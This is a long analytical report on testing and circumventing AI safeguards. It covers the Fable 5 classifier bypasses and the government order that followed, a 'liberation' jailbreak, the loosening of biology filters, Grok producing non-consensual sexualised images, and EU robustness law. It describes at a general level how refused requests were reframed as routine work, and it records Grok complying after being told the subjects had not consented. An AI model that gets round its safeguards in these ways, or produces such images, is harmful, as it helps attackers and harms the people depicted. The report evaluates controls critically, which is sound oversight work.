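| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The blocks in the last two rows form the "safety margin", so a disguised dangerous request has to look very safe to get through. Fortune (2026) reported early data from Anthropic showing that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any fallback. The remaining sessions could include both dangerous and harmless requests, so this figure doesn't give a false refusal rate.

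On long tasks, Fable 5 also often worked for a while before the controls stopped it. On an exploit-writing benchmark, the controls flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns.

### What testers had found before release

At launch, Anthropic said that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, in a statement quoted by ITPro. The system card gives a more mixed picture:

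| Tester | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task, in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | No success in 2,000 submissions |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Exploited a Firefox flaw, after five days adapting an earlier method |
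| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | Answers to single offensive questions within hours, and some multi-step attacks after about two more days |

About 98% of the bounty attempts targeted a different model, with a probe trained for that model. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, and a real attacker would want to do both.

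The UK institute's result is more informative because its testers attacked the final launch version. They found a partial jailbreak before the public release, but couldn't reliably get Fable 5 to complete long attacks. The institute warned that its testing window was short and that the time its testers needed to find the jailbreak doesn't show how Fable 5 compares with other models. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and wrote that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

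### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in its first week, found a way past its safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. He then described it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

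The next day, the government told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

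The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### What the bypass produced

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used published code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for the flaws but complied with the kinds of requests defenders make every day. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts.

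Anthropic called the bypass narrow and argued that it gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Because Opus 4.8 was also the fallback model, a user might have got the same findings even if the classifiers had blocked the request.

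This is good evidence that these outputs did little harm, but weaker evidence about what else the method could get Fable 5 to do. Fable 5's success on a task that Haiku 4.5 can also complete doesn't show whether the classifiers would have stopped a request for something only Fable 5 could do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-level models, but *Redeploying Fable 5* describes no attempt to use it on harder targets.

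Anthropic's account also changed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on 12 June, mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention exploit code. Anthropic later classed the bypass as minor, meaning that it reached only into the safety margin. However, its published categories put writing exploits under high-risk dual use. They list an exception for finding flaws that other models can find, but none for writing exploits. People could reasonably classify a script that checks a repair by triggering the flaw as either flaw-finding or exploit-writing.

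### The government's concern and its critics

The government never published the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes. The fullest public account came from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, on X. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks said that the bypass affected the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos 5's unrestricted abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In a post quoted by New Kerala (2026), Sacks argued that because Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation, it could hardly call a bypass of its guardrails "not 'serious'".

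This argument is about the capabilities that the control restricts, whereas Anthropic's is about what the bypass produced. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models national security threats because they fell below the level that Mythos had set. On that view, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same flaws matters little, because a weakness in its safeguards exposes only GPT-5.5's capabilities. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the research organisation Center for AI Safety, similarly argues that Fable 5 could pose risks serious enough to justify intervention if users could easily jailbreak its safeguards.

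But officials published no evidence that the bypass reached those abilities. They may also have had other reasons to act. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, although Anthropic said officials hadn't raised this when discussing the jailbreak with the company. The order is therefore poor evidence of how badly the classifiers had failed.

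Whether the safeguards failed depends on what Anthropic had claimed for them. It had claimed that Fable 5 gave users no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 did, not that nobody could bypass the safeguards. The published accounts of Amazon's findings don't contradict that claim. The bypass does count against the claim that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult", because Amazon found it within three days of release and Anthropic defended itself by saying the method was relatively simple. Anthropic could reply that a way into the safety margin doesn't break the safeguards, but Fable 5 had refused the request when it was made directly.

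Moussouris objected to treating the behaviour as a bypass. She argued that defenders need a model that can repair code and test the repair, so trying to remove that ability would make the model worse for defence. Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the order. Moussouris said that her colleagues hadn't yet read Amazon's report, so their support shows how much they valued the models but doesn't independently check the finding.

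Some critics faulted both sides. The AI commentator thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concluded that there had been no Fable jailbreak but that Anthropic should still have taken the model down. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the government's unpredictability and warned that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence available to everyone. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that the order might make AI companies less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government (Ma, *'It's not a jailbreak'*, 2026).

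The government reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. But Herrera and Nolan report that, according to many AI security experts, every current model can be jailbroken in some way and no known technique fixes that. If any single bypass were enough to withdraw a model, every model would have to be withdrawn. But a rule that counted only universal jailbreaks would ignore serious partial ones, which was Willison's objection to Anthropic's first contest.

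### What the repair established

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few responses that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure supports only the claim that the repair worked against the attack it was built for. Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it ran, how much they varied, or whether anyone revised the technique after seeing how the new classifier responded. Even a 1% success rate could be enough for someone who keeps trying. Account monitoring might catch that person first, or the model's response might be useless to them, but Anthropic doesn't report how often either happens.

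The 99% figure is also weak evidence about other techniques. Ming and colleagues found that retraining a classifier against one threat can give little protection against others, so Anthropic's new classifier could block one route into the safety margin and leave the rest open. To find out, testers would have to attack the repaired system with methods its developers hadn't seen.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had predicted any fix would. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so outsiders can't judge how much defensive work the repair prevents. The 99% figure doesn't show whether the repair mainly blocks useful work, as it would if Anthropic was right that the original behaviour was harmless, or closed a path towards something dangerous, as it would if the government was right.

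One independent body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the safeguards. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't say what the researchers tried, how long they spent or how often they succeeded. Their praise also applies to the old safeguards, which Amazon had bypassed, so it doesn't show that the new ones are better.

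Anthropic's sentence is the main public evidence of what CAISI concluded about Fable 5. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, with little apparent effect on the decision. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists assessments of several Chinese models among CAISI's updates, but no entry names Fable 5, although the summary of one joint exercise with the UK institute doesn't name its subject.

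Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. His statement doesn't include a technical standard that another company could test its own model against. But Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, which would at least let officials test a control before the public depends on it.

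### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

Anthropic responded to the dispute by proposing a common scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The sum of four scores determines a jailbreak's initial level.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's bypass |
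|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow | Zero, if weaker models produce the same findings |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or tasks | Above zero, since it exposed more than one flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill | Mixed, with simple requests but several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique | High, once press reports had described it |

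This case depends on the draft's first criterion, capability gain. A gain of zero ends the scoring, so on Anthropic's evidence the bypass is CJS-0 however easy it is to find or repeat. Someone who shared Sacks's view would ask what else the technique could extract from Fable 5. If it also uncovered flaws that no other model could find, the gain might be as high as 4. The scale therefore doesn't settle the June dispute, but it shows that someone still needs to try the same technique on harder targets.

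The initial score is a minimum, and assessors can raise it for factors not included in the scores, for example when a jailbreak exploits a basic ability and will take a long time to fix. Moussouris made a similar point about Amazon's finding, but used it to argue for leaving the behaviour alone. An assessor would have to decide whether a behaviour is hard to block because the control is weak or because the behaviour is part of legitimate work.

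A jailbreak's score can also fall without any improvement in the control. Anthropic gives the example of a user who jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before then, this would have been a severe jailbreak. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. By the same principle, a bypass of Fable 5 becomes less severe as rival models catch up. Scoring jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but falling scores wouldn't show that the classifiers were getting harder to bypass.

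The scale also has no rule for who should do the scoring. Developers have an interest in a low score, and Anthropic supplied most of the public evidence for a zero in this case. Other people can at least repeat the comparison with weaker models if they have the code and the outputs.

### If the model gives in but the classifiers hold

A separate dispute began shortly after the launch, when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said the hacker had persuaded the model to continue despite its refusals, but that the classifiers protecting against the worst dangers run separately and were still working. It also said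 that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the answers and that the others contained only general, publicly available information.

Bypassing one layer isn't enough to jailbreak the whole system. A customer who talks the shop's assistant into requesting a refund still doesn't get the money if the payment function holds the request. Anthropic's defence is reasonable for the same reason, provided a classifier actually covers the subject.

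For some of the hacker's subjects, that isn't clear. The new classifiers described in the system card cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and frontier AI development. They don't cover psychological manipulation, so the model's own refusal may be the main barrier there. An operator who relies on Fable 5 to refuse requests for help with manipulation would learn little from hearing that the bioweapons classifier had not been bypassed.

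A failed refusal matters even where a classifier covers the subject, because the classifier is then the only thing blocking the answer. Anthropic said a wider review of recent use found no dangerous content getting past the safeguards. The company conducted that review itself, and monitoring can miss the same disguised requests that a classifier misses.

### Loosening the biology classifiers

Two months after the launch, Anthropic loosened one of Fable 5's controls. At launch, the control blocked almost all biology questions, because Anthropic's tests suggested that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. It also blocked questions from people who wanted to understand a lab result or study for an exam.

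Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules to set out harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 still hands over requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it is not usable for professional biology research. Those requests now go to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so blocked users also get different answers.

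The 85% reduction in blocks is good evidence that ordinary users meet fewer of them, but not that the control is as strong as before. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 biology requests, 20 of them dangerous. The new one would block 150, which could include all 20 dangerous requests or none of them. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no detection rate and reports no new attempts by red teams to get past the revised version.

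Anthropic attributes the change to a classifier that has become better at distinguishing harmless questions from dual-use ones. That's plausible, since it rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier instead of just raising the blocking threshold. But a higher threshold alone could also have produced an 85% drop, while letting more dangerous requests through. To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic could run both versions on the same set of dangerous and harmless requests and publish how many of each kind each version blocks. It would also need to have experts attack the new version, because attackers may now be able to disguise dangerous requests as ones that the old version would have blocked as a precaution.

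## Who could tell whether Grok's announced restrictions worked?

Anyone with a photograph could check xAI's claims about Grok, whereas checking Anthropic's claims about Fable 5 took security experts and software for them to attack. In January 2026, after users had got Grok to make sexualised images of real people on a huge scale, xAI and its sister company X announced technical restrictions. Journalists soon found that some forbidden requests still worked, but they couldn't tell how often across the whole service. xAI said that it couldn't reliably count such images on part of the service either.

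### Three ways into the same tool

Users can reach Grok through a private chat inside X, a standalone app and website, or the @Grok account, which replies publicly to posts on X. On 23–24 December 2025, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the platform, including pictures of other people. Within days, users were editing pictures with Grok to make the people in them appear undressed.

Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Both estimates use data from X, so they exclude images people made privately in the standalone app.

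Grok already had external controls at the time. The fullest account of them is in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports the findings of an investigation under Canada's privacy law. xAI told the Commissioner that it filtered requests and outputs, partly with classifiers that detected key words such as "child", and compared images with lists of known abuse material. This comparison can't detect an image that Grok has just made. Because of these safeguards, xAI had rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images of a person) a "low" risk in its own assessment.

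X's assessment was also out of date. It covered Aurora, an image model that xAI replaced with Grok Imagine in July 2025. X didn't update the assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, two months after the scandal.

### What the companies announced

| Date | Measure | Where it applied | Probable kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Only paying subscribers can make images | @Grok | Account check in code |
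| 8 January | Block on requests for sexualised images of identifiable people | @Grok | Not disclosed |
| 14 January | The same block | Chat inside X, standalone Grok | Not disclosed |
| 14 January | Block on images of real people in bikinis or underwear, in countries where they are illegal | @Grok, chat inside X | Location check in code, plus an undisclosed way to recognise the images |
| January | Refined classifiers | Content moderation | Safety classifier |

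X described the restrictions only as "technological measures" in a public statement quoted by Kapoor (2026) in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. In 2025, outsiders could at least read xAI's corrections to Grok's system prompt, because the company published the prompt. The new block might have been another line in a prompt, a classifier or a change to the model's weights, and each would differ in how well it withstood persistent users and the move to the next model.

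The subscriber rule was easy to enforce but didn't cover every way to generate images. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* reports that image generation stayed free in the standalone app and in the chat inside X.

The main rule was much harder to enforce. According to Elon Musk, who runs both companies, Grok is supposed to allow some nudity of imaginary adults. A filter therefore has to distinguish real people from invented ones, and a photograph doesn't show whether its subject has consented. The companies told the Canadian Commissioner that they had no process for checking consent. A filter that refused every sexualised edit of a real person wouldn't need to check consent, but it would still have to recognise that the person was real.

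### Tests in January

xAI told the Commissioner that the block reached standalone Grok on 14 January. The next day, Gizmodo asked the standalone website for an image of Musk in a bikini and got one. The block may still have been rolling out, or it may not have recognised one of the best-known faces in the world.

Reuters ran a larger test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. Nine reporters submitted photographs of themselves and one another in clothes, and asked Grok to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They often told Grok that the subject hadn't consented. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

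Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, Reuters reporters had warned it that the subject was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. In a second batch on 27–28 January, Grok produced 29 images from 43 requests (67%). Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed something or the drop was random. If the requests were independent and nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten.

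These requests stated their purpose openly, so the results provide little evidence of how Grok would resist an adaptive attacker. They do show that getting this kind of image from Grok didn't require an adaptive attack. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests, so blocking them was technically possible. But Reuters didn't measure false refusals, and some of these rivals may also refuse much harmless photo editing.

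Grok failed to comply 24 times in all, but it described the request as inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it gave no answer, returned a generic error or produced pictures of different people. A tester who sees an error message can't tell whether a filter blocked the request or the server failed.

The restrictions seem to have worked better on the public account. Reuters found that @Grok was no longer producing the same flood of images. The non-profit AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in over half of the more than 20,000 Grok images it examined from 25 December to 1 January. In its sample from 13–14 January, the share was close to 10%. This is the best outside evidence of improvement, but it covers only a short period, and minimal attire is only a rough proxy for abuse. The limit to paying subscribers had also changed who was making the requests.

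### New images and old ones

By spring, reporters were mostly finding images that other people had made. NewsX reports that an NBC News review in April found dozens of sexualised, non-consensual images that people had posted on X in the previous month. X replied that it prohibited users from generating such deepfakes.

In June, WIRED looked at hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of well-known women, including a member of the US Congress (summarised in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). xAI and X didn't answer WIRED's questions, but the material disappeared soon afterwards.

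This is clear evidence that in June xAI was still hosting and showing people material that its rules forbade. It is weaker evidence that Grok was still generating such material, because the website hides when a user made an image. Some of the links had appeared on X only days before, but the images could have been older. Deleting the files stopped xAI from hosting them but had no effect on whether Grok would make them again. Grok keeps images private by default, so WIRED could see only what users had chosen to share.

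Researchers who spoke to WIRED thought that the filters added since January had reduced the "undressing" of real people, and fewer such images were appearing on X. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about tighter moderation, which suggests that the filters were blocking something they wanted, but a few complaints can't show how much still got through. To learn whether the generator itself had improved, somebody would have had to repeat the Reuters requests in June, on the same three routes and with new photographs.

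### What the companies showed Canada's Commissioner

Regulators can ask for figures that journalists can't get. In March 2026, X told the Commissioner that its actions had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". That figure was the main evidence of effectiveness in the findings published on 11 June, but the Commissioner didn't accept it as sufficient.

X hadn't said what total it had halved, so nobody could work out how many images remained. Users could still make and share sexualised deepfakes on X. xAI supplied no measure of effectiveness for standalone Grok. When the Commissioner asked how many harmful images of adults and minors Grok had generated, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown for the standalone product. X reported removing 126 posts after complaints from Canadian users, a number that depends on users noticing and reporting images.

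Even with a baseline, a halving would be hard to interpret. If N is the number of requests for forbidden images, p the share that succeed and q the share of the resulting images that the company detects, then the number of recorded violations is

V = N × p × q

The subscriber rule probably reduced N. If it halved the number of such requests, V would halve even if the filters stopped the same share of them as before. But the companies were also searching harder for violations, which raises q and could hide a real improvement in p. Judging the control requires knowing p, which X could have estimated by sending the system the same test requests before and after the change.

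The Commissioner also criticised the timing. The companies began their emergency response on 28 December but took more than ten days to introduce the technical measures. X nevertheless cited the incident in its updated risk assessment as proof that its response procedure was effective.

By June, xAI had described further measures, including better detection of requests to alter clothing and of images of minors, and new limits on users who don't pay. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada recognised these as layered safeguards to reduce the risk. But it objected that the companies had described what the measures "will improve" and had not demonstrated their effect so far.

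### The suspension the companies refused

The Commissioner recommended that the companies immediately suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that their safeguards were enough to prevent sexualised deepfakes. The companies replied that a suspension wasn't warranted, given their new measures.

X and xAI disagreed with the findings more generally. They said that abuse images have no place on their platforms, that they were taking all reasonable steps, and that "adversarial users" had purposely circumvented the safeguards. They also argued that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. In July, xAI acted on that view by suing a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). The Commissioner answered that the companies had built the tool, hosted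 it and offered it commercially. Adversarial users may explain some of the December images, but they don't explain the Reuters results, where most of the plain requests succeeded.

The companies have a better argument against the suspension itself, which would also have stopped harmless image editing. The Commissioner accepted that they had a legitimate interest in offering an image tool. The recommendation also set no numerical standard for "sufficient". If "sufficient" meant that Grok must never produce such an image, no amount of testing could have proved compliance.

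They did accept the Commissioner's other four recommendations:

- a yearly audit of all three versions of Grok by a qualified independent party, including statistics on effectiveness, until the issue is fully resolved
- proof within six months that they regularly look for deepfakes that have got past the safeguards, instead of waiting for an incident
- a formal process, also within six months, for anticipating privacy problems with new products
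- a progress report within three months on user warnings and on better reporting and assessment mechanisms.

The companies also promised the Commissioner quarterly reports, with statistics and supporting evidence on the effectiveness of their safeguards and their removal of violating content.

The audit could give outsiders much of the information they lack if the auditor chooses the test requests, tries to get around the safeguards and reports results for each version separately. The published commitment doesn't specify any of this.

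The three-month deadline passed in September, and the six-month one falls around 11 December. Neither the Commissioner nor the companies appear to have published a first quarterly report or an audit. The companies may have submitted one privately, since they promised the reports to the Commissioner, not to the public. X submitted a first quarterly report to Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, but it covered hate and terror content, according to *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

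If the evidence is unsatisfactory, the Commissioner has little direct power. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) notes that current law doesn't allow the Commissioner to issue orders. The alternative is going to federal court, which Commissioner Philippe Dufresne called lengthy and expensive in remarks reported in IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*.

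### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom is better placed to find out. It opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, called the announced measures "a welcome development" three days later, and kept investigating. It can require X to hand over information. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* describes a plan for Ofcom's researchers to also test X and its built-in Grok chat during February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controls. With both kinds of evidence, Ofcom could compare X's account of its filters with how they performed. It hasn't published the results.

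Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, narrows the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child abuse material. Ofcom has not made a finding on those duties, and would have to issue a provisional notice and hear X's response before making one. It promised another update before the end of the year.

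Ofcom did find one fault in X's age gates. Under certain conditions, users who hadn't proved they were adults could see the pornography behind them. X changed the system when Ofcom raised the problem. The fault wasn't directly related to the Grok reports, but the episode shows that an outside examiner can find a faulty control and get it changed when the company has to answer its questions.

The investigation concerns X, where people share the images, not the standalone Grok app. According to the law firm Katten, Britain's Online Safety Act treats an AI-made image on a social network like any other post, but does not cover some chatbots that people use alone. A decision about X might therefore not establish how well the safeguards work in the standalone app, for which xAI gave Canada no figures.

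### A court claim for permanent safeguards

Jess Asato, a British MP who had campaigned against "nudification" apps, sued xAI in the High Court on 3 June. She alleges that Grok generated sexualised images of her and a video of her being prepared for a sexual assault. Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) reports that her claim also cites system instructions that allegedly told Grok to "assume good intent" and said there were no restrictions on adult sexual content. If so, the system prompt encouraged Grok to produce material that the filters then had to catch. The court hasn't ruled on these allegations.

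In July, Asato asked for an order that would make xAI delete the images and adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" against new ones, according to the filing quoted in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court had not granted the order by 28 October, and xAI had not filed a defence when Reuters reported on the case in July. Oregon and Virginia have since sued xAI's parent company, SpaceX, over Grok's images (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

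xAI replaced Grok's image model twice between August 2024 and July 2025, so a "permanent" restriction would be hard to maintain. A filter that recognises Asato's face in one model's output might miss it in the next's. A court that granted the order would therefore also have to decide who retests Grok after each update and what result would count as a breach.

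## What do laws and official guidance require?

Few laws or official guidelines specify how a company must retest a control after an update, or what result counts as failure. The European Union's AI rules are detailed and binding, but their robustness requirement applies only from December 2027. In the United States, the general guidance is voluntary, and the most precise rules on updates cover only medical devices. Three questions help compare these texts: must a control withstand people who try to get around it, must the company test it again after a change, and must anyone outside the company see the evidence?

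### The EU's robustness duty

The EU's AI Act places its strictest technical duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines largely by their purpose, including recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The shop's refund assistant has no such purpose, so these duties wouldn't apply to it. They would apply to a company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants, even if the tool uses the same language model.

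*Article 15*, the European Commission's reproduction of this part of the EU AI Act, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also withstand unauthorised outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change how it operates, what it produces or how well it works.

An applicant who hides instructions in a CV fits that description well. A recruiter who prompts the tool to ignore a rule about age fits it less well, because the recruiter is an authorised user. That case probably falls under a separate duty to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Jailbreaking is common enough to count as reasonably foreseeable.

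The EU AI Act sets no maximum attack success rate. It requires providers to test against metrics and probability thresholds that they themselves set in advance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in this duty and in the corresponding one for general-purpose models.

Technical standards should fill in some of the detail, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites that delay as one reason for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

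### When an update requires a new assessment

A provider must assess a high-risk system before putting it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if

- the original assessment did not foresee or plan it, and
- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies its intended purpose.

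This rule is difficult to apply to a new language model because the duty to reassess the system begins only if compliance has changed, and the provider may have to test the updated system to find that out. The European Commission's Recital 128 sets a lower threshold, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, but a recital guides interpretation of the law and creates no duty.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) considers a vendor that replaces the model in a recruitment tool with a newer version, significantly changing the tool's accuracy. CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, concludes that how the Act treats this change depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated. It suggests that official guidelines should also address replaced guardrails, altered safety thresholds and system prompts that unlock new capabilities. The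 Commission was still preparing those guidelines when the paper came out.

Providers therefore have a reason to write a broad first assessment. If it already covers "later versions of the same model", switching to a later version may not count as a substantial change. That is reasonable if the assessment also specifies tests for each later version, but merely stating that the model may change would provide no evidence about the new version.

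Updating one AI system can also make another work less well, even if nobody has modified the second. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to warn staff if a patient deteriorates afterwards. The first system's maker releases a planned update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The second system sets its alarm thresholds from those scores, so its warnings may get worse although its own software is unchanged. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. A classifier tuned to an older model's replies could likewise get worse when the model is updated.

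The high-risk rules will cover most systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the rules begin to apply. A recruitment tool released in 2026 could therefore first come under the robustness duty when its model is swapped in 2028, if the swap counts as a significant change.

Most providers of systems with a listed purpose will assess their own compliance, and only biometric systems will sometimes need an outside assessor. Authorities can demand the technical documentation, and providers must give customers instructions that state the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The public has no general right to see the tests.

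### The ban on "nudification" apps

The EU's newest prohibition addresses circumvention more directly. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

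The ban covers systems designed to make such images. It also covers a general image tool if two conditions hold. First, users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the forbidden images without significant technical modification. Second, the tool lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct observed or reported misuse.

The regulation's recitals list prompt guardrails, classifiers, filters and usage restrictions among the possible safeguards. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The provider must account for foreseeable circumvention, so showing that a filter blocks direct requests is not an adequate defence if well-known rewordings get past it.

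The European Union's new ban on non-consensual images covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, a narrower range than the images at issue in the January dispute over Grok. Many bikini pictures fall outside the ban, and so might many of the images that Reuters obtained, because its reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. A high success rate in the Reuters test would not by itself prove a breach.

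The ban sets no schedule for retesting. A provider must correct misuse that comes to light, but the text doesn't explicitly require it to repeat earlier tests when it replaces the image model. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The Commission could address retesting in those guidelines.

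Testing safeguards against child abuse material raises a legal problem because a successful attack produces illegal images. The regulation allows for red teaming where national law gives the testers a defence. Outside testers may therefore be able to check such a filter lawfully in some countries but not in others.

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers to gather evidence than Canada's Privacy Commissioner had in the Grok case. It supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and, with some exceptions, systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Both descriptions appear to fit Grok. The office can order a company to give it access to a system and explain how it works, inspect the company's premises and appoint independent experts. It can also fine a company that doesn't cooperate up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day.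 If it finds a breach, it must publish the main content of its decision.

### The EU code for the most capable models

The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which could cause "systemic" harm, for example through weapons development or cyberattacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only this chapter.

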